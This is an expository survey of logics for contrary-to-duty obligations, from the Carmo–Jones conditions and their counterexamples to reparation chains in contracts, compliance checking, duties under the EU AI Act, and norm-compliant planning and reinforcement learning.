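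The definition of O(B/A) requires a conditional duty to hold in every narrower context where one can still fulfil it. Condition 5(e) makes this requirement a general law, so it is enough to check that B is obligatory in the context A itself. Benzmüller and colleagues use this simpler definition.

According to the University of Hawaii's *“A new approach to contrary-to-duty obligations” characterized*, Carmo and Jones conjectured in 1997 that they could simply add 5(e) to the first four conditions. Kjos-Hanssen had already given a counterexample in November 1996, in a term paper he wrote at the University of Oslo with Jones as his adviser (*Models of the Chisholm set*, Kjos-Hanssen 2016). Carmo and Jones responded in 2002 by weakening 5(c), so that two duties combine only if one can fulfil both in the context. Their 2013 paper kept the weaker 5(c) alongside 5(a), 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e).

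### The conflict between 5(d) and 5(e)

Weakening 5(c) was not enough. In 2017, Kjos-Hanssen, in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derived an absurd result from 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) alone. In Chisholm's example, the proof starts from Jones's duty to go and runs as follows:

1. In the context of all worlds, he ought to go.
2. In the context "he goes or does not tell them", he ought to go. (from 1 by 5(e), since going is still possible there)
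3. In the context of all worlds, it ought to be that if he goes or does not tell them, he goes. (from 2 by 5(d))
4. In the context of all worlds, he ought to go or tell them. (the same proposition as in 3)
5. In the context where he stays at home, he ought to go or tell them. (from 4 by 5(e), since he can still tell them)
6. In the context where he stays at home, he ought to tell them. (from 5 by 5(b))

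So if Jones ought to go, it follows that if he stays at home, he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. The proof works equally well with "he burns their house down" in place of "he tells them", so Prior's objection to von Wright also applies to this much more elaborate logic.

The proof also works with "he does not tell them", so once Jones has decided to stay at home, he has an actual duty to tell them and an actual duty not to. This is Chisholm's conflict again, now between two actual duties. The weaker 5(c) only prevents the logic from combining the two duties into a single impossible one.

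Line 4 weakens the content of a duty, and line 5 then strengthens its condition. The two-phase logic of van der Torre and Tan forbids this order of steps. For example, if you ought to mail a letter, it may be harmless to conclude that you ought to mail it or burn it. But that conclusion should not carry over to the case where you do not mail it, because then the only way to comply is to burn it.

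Carmo and Jones noticed in 2002 that these three conditions might cause trouble together, and the 2013 version still contained them. Benzmüller and colleagues translated that version into higher-order logic so that existing theorem provers could work with it. They describe the logic as immune to the well-known contrary-to-duty paradoxes. This claim is hard to accept, since their list includes all three conditions and Kjos-Hanssen's proof therefore applies.

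In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) extended the same translation to encode Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must grant all other agents rights to freedom and well-being. They cite András Kornai's proposal to use Gewirth's principle as a safeguard for artificial general intelligence. A machine that reasoned with 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) would lose all guidance once it broke an unconditional duty, because almost any further act and its omission would both be obligatory.

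### Why a student without an A ought to get a C

Carmo and Jones revised the conditions again in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022), which introduced 5(f) and 5(g). They had shown earlier that 5(f) follows from 5(a) to 5(d). A system can therefore have 5(f) without 5(d), and in such a system the 2017 proof fails at line 3.

In April 2026 Kjos-Hanssen showed that 5(f) brings back a milder form of the problem. Suppose James takes an exam graded A, B, C, D or F. Given that he gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A, and given that he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C.

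1. Given an A or a B, it ought to be an A or a C. (by 5(b), since a C is not available in this context)
2. Given a C or a D, it ought to be an A or a C. (by 5(b), since an A is not available in this context)
3. Given any grade from A to D, it ought to be an A or a C. (from 1 and 2 by 5(f))
4. Given a B, a C or a D, it ought to be an A or a C. (from 3 by 5(e), since a C is still possible)
5. Given a B, a C or a D, it ought to be a C. (from 4 by 5(b))

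So if James does not get an A but still passes, he ought to get a C, although a B is possible and better. By 5(e) again, he ought to get a C even if his only options are a B and a C. If a code adds the obvious rule that he ought to get a B in that situation, he has two conflicting duties. In Kjos-Hanssen's other version of the case, a man's favourite is Alice. If he cannot marry her, he ought to remain a lonely bachelor, although he also quite likes her sister.

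Line 3 is harmless by itself, because James can satisfy it by getting an A. The mistake is in line 4, which keeps the duty after removing the only grade that made it reasonable. Ranking the grades confirms this. If A ranks first and B second, "an A or a C" is true in the best case while an A is available, but false once it isn't, because the best case is then a B. Rankings satisfy 5(b) and 5(f) but not 5(e).

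### A single forbidden world

Kjos-Hanssen's 2026 paper also describes every model of the full 1997 system, meaning 5(a) to 5(e) with the original 5(c). If the number of worlds is finite, there are only three kinds:

- Nothing is obligatory in any context.
- In each context, the only obligatory propositions are those that are true throughout it.
- There is one forbidden world. In each context, a proposition is obligatory if it is true in at least one world there and in every world there apart from the forbidden one.

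The restriction to one forbidden world follows from the conflict result. Suppose that some duty fails in two worlds of a context. By the reasoning of the 2017 proof, once someone has broken the duty, anything still possible is obligatory, so each of the two worlds is obligatory. The original 5(c) combines these into an impossible duty, which 5(a) excludes. Every duty therefore fails in at most one world of its context. Two different worlds cannot both be forbidden either, because in a context containing only those two, someone would have to avoid both.

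Jones can stay at home in two ways, with or without calling. In the full 1997 system, it therefore cannot be true that he ought to go, which is the first sentence of the example the logic was meant to handle. But Carmo and Jones only conjectured that 5(e) could be added to the other conditions, and they had weakened 5(c) by 2002. Kjos-Hanssen leaves open whether the system with the weaker 5(c) has a similar classification. He checked all his proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

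### Rankings as a repair

Prakken and Sergot had argued that a logic of contrary-to-duty obligations needs a ranking of worlds. Carmo and Jones disagreed in 2002, as they thought the key was which facts are settled.

Kjos-Hanssen (2017) argues that 5(d) and 5(e) belong to two different ideas of obligation, both based on the ideal worlds of a context. On the first, a proposition is obligatory if it is true in all the ideal worlds, as in semantics that rank worlds. Then 5(d) can hold, but 5(e) is too strong. On the second, a proposition is obligatory only if, within the context, it is true in exactly the ideal worlds. An obligation to go then no longer implies an obligation to go or tell them, so 5(e) is reasonable and 5(d) is not.

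To repair the logic on the first idea, Kjos-Hanssen restricts 5(e) to narrower contexts that keep at least one of the wider context's ideal worlds. This blocks the 2017 proof at line 5, since Jones goes in every ideal world, and the exam proof at line 4, which removes the A. The restricted condition corresponds to rational monotony, the limited form of strengthening that holds in Åqvist's system G. He also recovers a ranking from the ideal worlds, in which one world is at least as good as another if it is ideal in every context where the other is ideal.

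Gabbay and Schlechta had arrived at rankings in a different way. In a finite model, the original 5(c) guarantees that each context with any duties has a strongest one, the conjunction of them all. They show that this strongest duty behaves like a choice of best worlds, and that the extra requirement in the definition of O(B/A) makes the choice correspond to a ranking. They find it inconsistent that only conditional duties rely on this extra requirement, and that conditional duties are the same in every world while actual and ideal duties vary.

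They also found that the 2002 axioms do not prove every inference that is valid in the models. Suppose you ought to carry an umbrella given that you carry one and it rains, and also given that you carry one and it does not rain. Then, by 5(d), you ought to carry one given that you carry one, but the axioms do not prove this. Carmo and Jones had claimed only that the axioms were sound. The axioms of their 2013 system prove every formula valid in all finite models.

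Gabbay and Schlechta also criticise 5(d), less convincingly, for a consequence it shares with Åqvist's axiom Sh. If you ought to post a letter given that you water the plants, 5(d) makes it obligatory in general either to do both or to leave the plants unwatered. They say that this does not seem a good obligation, but it doesn't permit anyone to neglect the plants. Condition 5(d) causes problems only when combined with an unrestricted 5(e).

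Their simplified system has a ranking and one set of open worlds. They chose a single set because they were mainly interested in formal properties, but using only one removes the distinction between ideal and actual duties, which is the most useful part of the original. One could instead keep both sets and look for the best worlds in each. In the four-world ranking for Chisholm's example, the best world in pv(w) is the one where Jones goes and calls, and the best in av(w) is the one where he stays at home and says nothing. These give the right ideal and actual duties without using 5(e).

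The remaining choice is how to define O(B/A) in such a ranking. Carmo and Jones's definition covers every narrower context, including those with only two worlds. In a ranking, it therefore requires every A-world with B to be better than every A-world without B, a rule that Prakken and Sergot dismissed as much too strong. Its advantage is that Chisholm's sentences then determine the whole ranking and place unannounced help above no help. Hansson's definition is less demanding, but it no longer lets one detach a duty merely because its condition is fixed. Someone must first judge whether any other fixed fact matters, as the court did in the Riggs case.

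### Several breaches in a row

Two sets of open worlds also account for only some of the library's rules. Suppose a borrower has a late book and has decided not to pay the fine. The lateness is fixed whatever she decides, but the failure to pay is fixed only by her decision. Her ideal obligation is to pay and keep her card, and her actual obligation is to hand the card in. Her original duty to return the book on time is now neither ideal nor actual, because she returns it late in every open world.

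Gabbay and Schlechta's definition would still count that breach as a violation. Under it, someone violates O(B/A) if the duty held at some earlier point when A and B were possible together, and now A is true and B is false. This definition requires operators that refer to earlier situations, and the original operators do not.

Now suppose she has also decided to keep the card, and the rules ban borrowers who do that from the reading room. Her actual duty is to stay out. Handing in the card is no longer an actual duty. It remains only as a conditional duty and as one option in the ideal duty either to pay or to hand in the card. The logic has only two operators for the four duties that the library's rules set out in order of preference.

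## Chains of reparation in contracts and legal compliance

The library's rules put four duties in order, and each after the first applies only if the borrower has broken the ones before it. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) introduced an operator, ⊗, that puts such a list into a single formula. In a ⊗ b ⊗ c, a is due. If a does not happen, b is due, and if b does not happen either, c is due. Such a formula is a reparation chain and can have any number of links.

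The chain resembles "a or b or c", but unlike in an ordinary "or", the order matters. The primary obligation is a, and each later link only makes up for the failure to fulfil the ones before it.

### From separate clauses to one chain

Drafters usually spread a chain over several clauses. Take a contract of sale with three of them, where the arrow leads from the conditions of a duty to its content:

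1. delivered ⇒ a (the buyer pays €10,000 within 7 days of delivery)
2. delivered, ¬a ⇒ b (she pays €10,500 within 14 days)
3. delivered, ¬a, ¬b ⇒ c (she returns the goods)

The logic has a rule for merging such clauses. If one clause requires a, and another requires b on condition that a has failed, they combine into a clause that requires a ⊗ b under the remaining conditions of both. A duty that applies when several successive links have failed goes into the chain right after the last of them. For the contract, this gives:

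4. delivered ⇒ a ⊗ b (from 1 and 2)
5. delivered ⇒ a ⊗ b ⊗ c (from 4 and 3)

Another rule removes redundant clauses. Clauses 1 and 4 are redundant because line 5 has the same condition and begins the same way. Clauses 2 and 3 are redundant because each only repeats a later link of the chain for the case where the earlier links have failed. Only line 5 remains. Removal must come after all merging, because a clause that one chain makes redundant may still be needed to form another.

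Merging the clauses changes the verdict on a buyer who pays €10,500 on day 12. Under the separate clauses, she breaks clause 1 and obeys clause 2, and nothing connects the two. Under line 5, her payment makes up for being late. Governatori and Rotolo think only the second verdict is acceptable, because a duty and its reparation belong to a single regulation.

Chisholm's rules become h ⇒ t and the unconditional chain h ⊗ ¬t. If Jones stays at home, he can satisfy the chain only by not telling his neighbours he is coming, so he ought not to tell them. Governatori and Rotolo keep his duty to go in force because they find it odd to say that violating a duty cancels it.

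Lang's *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (2020) translates a substantial fragment of the logics built on ⊗ into classical modal logic. Within that fragment, ⊗ is a convenient notation for what can also be written without it.

### Three buyers

Clause 3 sets no deadline for returning the goods. A buyer who pays nothing could therefore keep promising to return them tomorrow, and there would never be a day on which she was in breach. Suppose the parties add that she must return them by day 21. Three buyers then fare as follows:

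| Buyer | a, by day 7 | b, by day 14 | c, by day 21 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria pays €10,000 on day 5 | kept | not due | not due | fully compliant |
| Tom pays €10,500 on day 12 | broken | kept | not due | compliant after repair |
| Eva pays €10,000 on day 12 and keeps the goods | broken | broken | broken | in breach |

Governatori and Rotolo call these situations ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal. Eva is only €500 short, but each obligation in the chain is either met or violated, so she is in the same class as a buyer who keeps the goods and never pays. By day 21 she ought to return goods she has nearly paid for, but the contract does not mention a refund. That omission is a flaw in the contract rather than the logic, and a drafter who tested a case like Eva's would notice it before anyone signed.

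The middle category, compliant after repair, is also coarse. It includes both Tom, who broke only one link, and a buyer who broke two by paying nothing and returning the goods on day 20. Governatori and Rotolo left degrees of violation to future work. Counting the broken links would be a simple way to start measuring them.

Suppose a consumer law outside the contract rules out surcharges for late payment, so that a late buyer must not pay €10,500. Merging this rule with clause 1 gives a ⊗ ¬b. In the 2006 logic, opposite reparations for the same breach cancel each other out and the next link moves up, which gives a ⊗ c. A buyer who misses day 7 must now return the goods and no longer has a second week to pay, even though the law was meant to protect late buyers.

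Governatori and Rotolo's later version of the logic, in their 2019 paper, avoids this by letting a link come into force only if every earlier link was in force and the party broke it. If the consumer law overrides the surcharge, b never comes into force, and so neither does c. Similarly, a buyer who was entitled to withhold payment, for example because the goods were defective, had no duty to pay within 7 days, so she owes no surcharge.

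### Checking a business process

Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, describes Regorous, a program that checks how a company works against a set of rules. The company supplies a process model, which is a diagram of its tasks and the order in which they can happen. For example, if task A leads either to C or to B, and after B come D and E in either order, the process has three possible runs: A-C, A-B-D-E and A-B-E-D. The users attach to each task a description of its effects, such as "the invoice is paid". For every run, Regorous then goes through the tasks in order:

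1. It adds the effects of the task to the current state. A new effect replaces any old one that it contradicts.
2. It works out which duties come into force in this state, and adds them to those carried over from earlier tasks.
3. It sorts the duties into fulfilled, violated and pending.
4. For each violated duty, it checks whether the run compensates for the violation.

A process fully complies if all its runs do, and partially complies if at least one does. When a run fails, Regorous reports the tasks and rules responsible. Suppose Eva's company sends large invoices to a second manager, who releases the original amount on day 12. Before any invoice had taken this route, Regorous would find that it ends in a breach.

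Governatori gives two definitions of compensation, which differ on whether a repair can itself be repaired. Under his main definition, a party compensates for a violation by fulfilling the reparation, or by compensating in turn for failing to fulfil it. His stricter definition allows only the first option. The buyer who returns the goods on day 20 is compliant after repair under the main definition but in breach under the stricter one.

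Governatori reports a test from May and June 2012 on the complaint-handling section of Australia's consumer protection code for telecommunications, which was due to take effect that September. The section has about 100 clauses and relies on a list of about 120 defined terms. Translating the section by hand produced 176 rules with 223 basic propositions. A company subject to the code took part. It had no process models, so its experts helped to draw them.

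Regorous found several areas where the company's existing practice would break the new code. The company already knew about some of them, but others were new to its analysts and turned out to be genuine. The researchers then corrected the processes and added new ones that the code required, making six models in all. Five took seconds to check, and the largest, with 41 tasks and 12 decision points, took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

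This is good evidence that the method can handle a real code and find problems that people have missed. It is weaker evidence of how reliable the method is, because Governatori does not say how many of the problems were new or how many Regorous overlooked. Speed could also be a problem, since the program checks every run separately, and ten tasks that can happen in any order have more than 3.6 million possible runs. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) describes a later application of the same tool.

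Some rival checkers use temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "at some time" but none for obligation. One can write a ban on collecting data as "the company never collects data". Permission is the absence of a ban, so permission to collect data becomes "the company collects data at some time". As *Thou Shalt is not You Will* warns, this confuses what someone may do with what they will do. Under this encoding, a company that collected data illegally would count as having had permission to collect it.

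### Deadlines and duties that outlast them

Under the Australian code, a company must acknowledge a complaint made by telephone immediately and one made by email within two working days. The email rule is what Governatori calls an achievement obligation, because doing the act once within the period is enough. A maintenance obligation must be met throughout a period. For example, the company must not take credit management action over a disputed amount while it knows that the complaint is unresolved.

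A party can fulfil some achievement obligations before they come into force. A buyer can pay before delivery, for example, though nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. If the sales contract does not allow for early payment, a checker will count a buyer who paid in advance as not having paid.

Many duties persist after their deadline. If a company must acknowledge an email within two working days and fails to, it has violated the duty but still has to acknowledge the email. Governatori calls such a duty perdurant. In the Australian code, only 5 of the 90 distinct achievement obligations lapse once a company violates them, so a logic that ended every duty at its deadline would misrepresent most of them.

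In the sales contract, the duty to pay €10,000 does lapse, because a duty to pay €10,500 replaces it. The parties could instead have kept the €10,000 due and added a late fee of €500. A late buyer would owe the same total, but the two versions differ if she pays only €500. Under the original contract she has not fulfilled any duty, while under the other she has made up for the delay and still owes the price of the goods.

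### Penalty or price

It is debatable whether Tom broke his contract or just chose to pay more for an extra week. Governatori and Rotolo's account has elements of both views. They write that, to the person bound by it, a rule can mean "do x or you will be sanctioned", and that even the second option can be acceptable. But they also call the sanction an exception to the primary obligation and rank a repaired breach below full compliance.

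Their logic can express either view. If the extra €500 is a price, the contract should require the buyer to pay either €10,000 within 7 days or €10,500 within 14, and Tom is as compliant as Maria. If it is a penalty, the contract should use the chain, and Tom has committed a breach and repaired it. The logic does not determine which one the parties meant.

The difference matters in practice only if some other rule refers to the breach. Suppose the seller may end a long-term supply agreement after three late payments. A payment like Tom's counts towards the three only if the €500 is a penalty rather than a price. Another sign of a penalty is that one cannot pay it in advance. In Governatori's example, a restaurant must display its alcohol licence and, if it does not, pay a fine, which it cannot pay before the violation. A restaurant that could pay in advance would in effect be buying permission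 not to display the licence.

The merging rule causes a more serious problem, because it treats every contrary-to-duty obligation as a reparation. Governatori and Rotolo apply it to the gentle murder, where the two rules combine into ¬m ⊗ g. A gentle murder is then sub-ideal, so Smith is compliant after repair, just like Tom. This is wrong, since killing Jones gently makes the murder less bad but does not make up for it. The owner of an inland cottage with a white fence would also count as having repaired the breach, although Prakken and Sergot insisted that he still has to pay any fine for the fence.

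*Thou Shalt is not You Will* offers a solution by treating compensatory obligations as a separate class. Fulfilling one makes the situation legal again, if less than ideal, whereas fulfilling other contrary-to-duty obligations need not. A drafter could then use ⊗ for the late payment and write the duty to be gentle as a separate rule. But this works only if the logic no longer merges clauses automatically, because the gentle murder rules have the form the merging rule applies to. Someone who understands the code has to decide instead which duties repair a breach.

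### Duties after a breach in the EU AI Act

Lawniczak points out that Article 20 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to take corrective action when it believes, or has reason to believe, that the system does not comply. A provider with good reason to suspect a fault must therefore act even if there is none, in which case nobody has broken the primary obligation that the system comply. And if a system has a fault that nobody had reason to suspect, Article 20 does not yet require anything. The duty is contrary-to-duty only when the suspicion is correct, so Article 20 is not a true chain of "comply, or else take corrective action", and the merging rule does not apply to it.

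The corrective actions, such as a fix or a recall, do not form a chain either, because the provider must take whichever is appropriate. Governatori and Rotolo discuss a similar case in which a boy has eaten a cake meant for guests, and his mother tells him to buy another or apologise. Their language has no "or", so they use two chains, with the alternatives in opposite orders. This works for the boy because he may choose either alternative, but a provider may not choose a software fix if only a recall would be appropriate.

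Other provisions impose duties because of someone else's failure. Under Article 23, an importer who has sufficient reason to think that a high-risk system does not conform, or comes with falsified documents, must keep it off the market until it conforms. The importer may have done nothing wrong. In Governatori's terms this is a maintenance obligation, since it lasts until somebody fixes the system.

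Article 36, which requires an authority to sanction a notified body that fails in its obligations, is harder to express as a chain. The merging rule would combine the body's duty and the authority's duty into one chain, in which the authority's sanction repairs the body's breach. If the authority did nothing, its omission would leave the body's breach unrepaired. To avoid this, a logic has to represent who bears each duty.

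The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which leaves the wording of Articles 20, 23 and 36 unchanged but allows exceptions to Articles 20 and 23. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product safety law offers at least equal protection, so that particular duties in Articles 17 to 25 can be limited for the products concerned.

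The amendment also adds rules about other people's failures. If a notified body tests systems inadequately on the Commission's behalf, the Commission "may withdraw the delegation", which is a permission, whereas Article 36 imposes a duty. Another addition bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not intended for this but could foreseeably be used for it, the provider can avoid the ban by having adequate safeguards, which must include measures to correct reported misuse. Being ready to correct a user's misuse is therefore part of the provider's primary obligation, not a reparation for breaking it.

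EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of legislation, lists the Act as in force, but not all of it applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, so Article 36 already binds the authorities. Article 20 does not yet bind any provider. It and Article 23 are among the rules for high-risk systems, which will apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

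Lawniczak also encoded some of the Act's contrary-to-duty provisions in the Carmo–Jones logic, using an existing translation for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The automated tools handled them without difficulty, but the translation includes the three conditions from which Kjos-Hanssen derived his absurd result. Once a system fails to comply, the logic can therefore yield both a duty to recall it and a duty not to recall it. Checking the encoded articles for consistency would not reveal this, because the logic does not combine the two duties into a contradiction.

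Keeping track of who bears each duty proved harder. Lawniczak first tried a logic of agency and time, but the software could not find a model to confirm that its axioms were consistent. Two extensions of the Carmo–Jones logic followed. One has a separate obligation operator for each type of agent, such as providers or importers, but it cannot single out a subgroup within a type. The other can, but it handles contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. The first might be enough for Article 36, where only the notified body and the authority need to be distinguished.

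## Planning and learning methods for machines that have broken a rule

The simplest way to make a machine obey rules is to filter out every forbidden action before the machine chooses. This works as long as a legal action is left. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that is heading for an obstacle too fast to stop and can avoid it only by crossing a double line. Hitting the obstacle and crossing the line both break a rule, so the filter removes both, but the car cannot refuse to act as a chatbot can, and it will do one or the other within seconds.

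Machines also break rules when they could have complied, and training seldom eliminates violations. A robot that has strayed into a forbidden area needs guidance on what to do there, which the rule against entering does not provide.

Writing the missing duty into the specification is not always enough. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses a game in which a merchant ought to stay out of dangerous areas and, if bandits attack it in one, ought to hand over its goods. One could write both duties as a single formula of temporal logic: the merchant is never in a dangerous area, and whenever bandits attack it in one, it hands over its goods. But the second half follows from the first, since a merchant that never enters a dangerous area is never attacked there. The formula is therefore equivalent to the ban alone, just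 as Chisholm's third sentence became redundant in SDL when O stood in front of the whole conditional. Once the merchant enters a dangerous area, the formula is false whatever the merchant does next, so an agent that aims only to make the formula true has no reason to hand over its goods.

### Planners that minimise violation

Censi and colleagues, who worked on driverless cars at the company nuTonomy, do without the idea of an infeasible option. Every trajectory stays available, however bad, and the planner looks for the least bad one. They call their specification a rulebook. It consists of a set of rules and a priority order among them. Each rule is a function that gives a trajectory a score, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. To find out whether trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y:

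1. Score both trajectories on every rule.
2. List the rules on which x scores worse than y.
3. If, for each rule on the list, x scores better than y on some higher-ranked rule, then x is at least as good as y.

The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, so the car crosses the line.

The scores matter most when a violation is unavoidable. If a speed limit of 45 km/h is scored only as kept or broken, a car that has exceeded it once cannot improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues instead score the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid hitting someone brakes as hard as it can. This handles cases like the gentle murder without a second rule, because the milder violation gets a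 lower score.

A contrary-to-duty obligation to do something else, such as putting up a sign, needs its own rule. That rule's score is above zero only if the breach has happened and the repair has not. Chisholm's example needs three rules, one for each violation marker in Meyer's version. If the rule against staying at home ranks highest, going unannounced is better than staying at home and saying nothing, whereas counting violations leaves the two tied.

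A past breach is part of every trajectory still open to the car. If scores add up over time, the breach doesn't affect how these trajectories compare, and the planner picks the best of them, just as the betterness relation picks out the best worlds among those where the breach is given. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), however, scores violations from 0 to 1 at each moment and allows these scores to be combined by taking their maximum instead. A car that has come very close to a cyclist can then come equally close again without worsening its score.

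The rank of a repair rule also needs care. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others never reverses an existing strict preference. New rules can therefore be added safely at the bottom, but there they only break ties. Any rule about comfort or route length would override a repair duty ranked there.

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tests a planner with six ranked rules. Avoiding collisions comes first, then staying inside the solid and dashed lane lines, then aligning with the lane, and finally a minimum and a maximum speed. In one scenario, the planner could keep the car moving only by changing lanes. It stopped the car instead, breaking the minimum speed rule because the speed rules rank below the lane line rules. The planner chooses which rule to break, but none of the six rules creates an obligation that depends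 on an earlier breach.

### Supervisors that compute the duties in force

A planner needs to predict where each trajectory leads, and many machines have to learn this from experience. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. From these actions and rewards it learns a policy, which selects an action in every state to collect as much reward as possible over time.

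In 2021 Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori proposed a normative supervisor for such agents. At each step, a supervisor of this kind does the following:

1. It translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, the logic that Governatori and Rotolo used for the pragmatic oddity.
2. A theorem prover works out which duties are in force.
3. The supervisor passes on the legal actions, and the agent takes the one from which it expects the most reward.
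4. If no action is legal, the supervisor has to fall back on the least bad one.

The supervisor recomputes the duties in every state, which suits contrary-to-duty obligations well. A breach becomes another fact from which the prover can derive a duty to repair the breach.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out two weaknesses. The supervisor does not look ahead, so it can allow an action that is legal now but makes a violation unavoidable later. And when every action is illegal, the agent is poorly prepared to choose, because it has learned to predict rewards but not violations.

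Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, moved the supervisor into training to teach the agent to avoid violations itself. The theorem prover checks the agent's actions, the agent is punished for violations, and it learns to avoid them as an objective separate from its task. Neufeld found that this worked whatever the size of the punishment. But the method, called norm-guided reinforcement learning, could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. An all-or-nothing punishment would explain this. An agent in a forbidden area breaks the ban whatever it does there, so it receives the same punishment whether or not it complies with the duty that the breach brings into force. SDL had the same problem because it divides worlds into only two classes.

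### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes its name from the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. In this method, an authority writes specifications in temporal logic and attaches a reward to each, which the agent collects when it satisfies the specification.

With conditional norms this can backfire, because an agent also satisfies a norm when its condition is false. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan give an example in which the merchant must not take wood from trees. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it delivers to the market, and the bolt adds r points for every step without a violation. They use a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay.

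- To make the merchant leave the wood alone, r has to be above 103.1.
- To stop it from lingering among the bandits just to collect r for longer, r has to be below 60.0.

No value of r meets both conditions. They therefore reversed the method, so that the agent loses points for violations and gains none for compliance:

1. For each duty O(B/A), write the formula "at some point, A is true and B is false".
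2. Turn the formula into an automaton, a simple device that tracks events and reaches a final state when the violation occurs.
3. Subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever this happens.
4. Reset the automaton, so that a later violation costs points too.

This is Anderson's definition of obligation with a number in place of the constant V. Each norm has its own penalty, much as each norm had its own violation marker in Meyer's reply about the gentle murder. A merchant that enters a dangerous area receives one penalty for entering and another if it refuses to hand over its goods, so the second duty is no longer redundant.

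The researchers tested this on a map with two dangerous areas. Without norms, the trained merchant took the richest route and fought the bandits. With norms, it lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for keeping its goods during an attack. They forced it to pass through the first area, where it handed over its goods. It then avoided the second, although that route would have brought in more resources. Without the reset in step 4, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because it had already broken the ban.

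The second penalty is so large because the merchant loses a great deal by handing over the goods, and a smaller penalty would not outweigh that loss. The penalties therefore do not measure how serious the breaches are. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced the guesswork with an algorithm that computes the smallest sufficient penalties from a ranking of the norms. For the same two norms, it found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, whichever norm they ranked higher.

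The ranking does matter when norms conflict. In another test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset, and every route passed through a dangerous area. Given only the ban on dangerous areas, it walked in circles near its home until time ran out. When the duty to reach the market ranked above the ban, it crossed one dangerous area and avoided the other. Computing the two penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, which rules the algorithm out for much larger problems.

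### A Pac-Man that pauses after eating a ghost

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, combined restraining bolts with neural networks, which can handle far more states. Their agent plays Pac-Man in a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts, and eating a ghost earns it 200 points. The hardest set of norms had three parts:

- Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
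- It must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. This norm takes priority over the ban.
- If it eats a ghost, it must stop for one turn.

The last norm is the contrary-to-duty obligation, and the conflict between the other two ensures that it comes into force. The table gives averages per game for one of the two learning algorithms used, across 20 trained agents that each played 10,000 games.

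| | Without norms | With norms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the deadline for eating a ghost | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Ghosts eaten | 3.64 | 1.10 |
| Failures to stop afterwards | 3.39 | 0.003 |
| Games won | 85% | 90% |
| Score | 1,498 | 1,030 |

Failures to stop dropped partly because Pac-Man ate fewer ghosts, but the failure rate per ghost eaten also fell, from about 93% to 0.3%. With the other algorithm, Pac-Man never failed to stop, but it missed the deadline in 12% of games. The duty to stop was easy, though, because losing a turn lowers the score by only one point, while the merchant had to give up everything it carried.

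When the only rule was a ban on eating ghosts, agents with restraining bolts broke it fewer than 0.01 times per game, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 times for two rival methods. An earlier normative supervisor allowed 0.02 to 0.04 violations per game, but in a larger maze where ghosts were easier to avoid. None of these comparisons involved a contrary-to-duty obligation.

The researchers searched for suitable penalties by training agents with 100 different combinations for each set of norms. They also gave up the strict ranking, arguing that a driverless car that gives absolute priority to avoiding collisions will never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Their search therefore accepts slightly more violations of an important norm if this means far fewer violations of a lesser one. The same objection applies to a rulebook that puts collisions at the top, if its planner takes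 small risks into account.

### Keeping violations separate from reward

Alcaraz stresses that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty built into the reward function. Two recent methods therefore keep the norms separate from the reward.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the highest-reward policy among those that satisfy a deontic constraint. The constraint can include probabilities, for example that the agent ought to have at least a 50% chance of reaching its goal without falling into a pit. The algorithm improves the policy step by step and is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

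This method is designed to avoid violations. Like the filter, it has no policy to choose if none satisfies the constraint, and Makarova and Abbas do not yet deal with conflicts between norms. But because its constraints are probabilistic, they can include duties that apply after a breach. A designer could require a 95% chance that the merchant never enters a dangerous area, and a 99% chance that it never keeps its goods when attacked there. The first requirement does not imply the second, so the duty to hand over the goods is no longer redundant.

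In Alcaraz's system, models of the parties concerned, such as a taxi company and the police, supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the current state. If the norm applies and the agent has broken it, the agent receives a violation signal. The agent learns to predict future violations and future rewards separately. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations.

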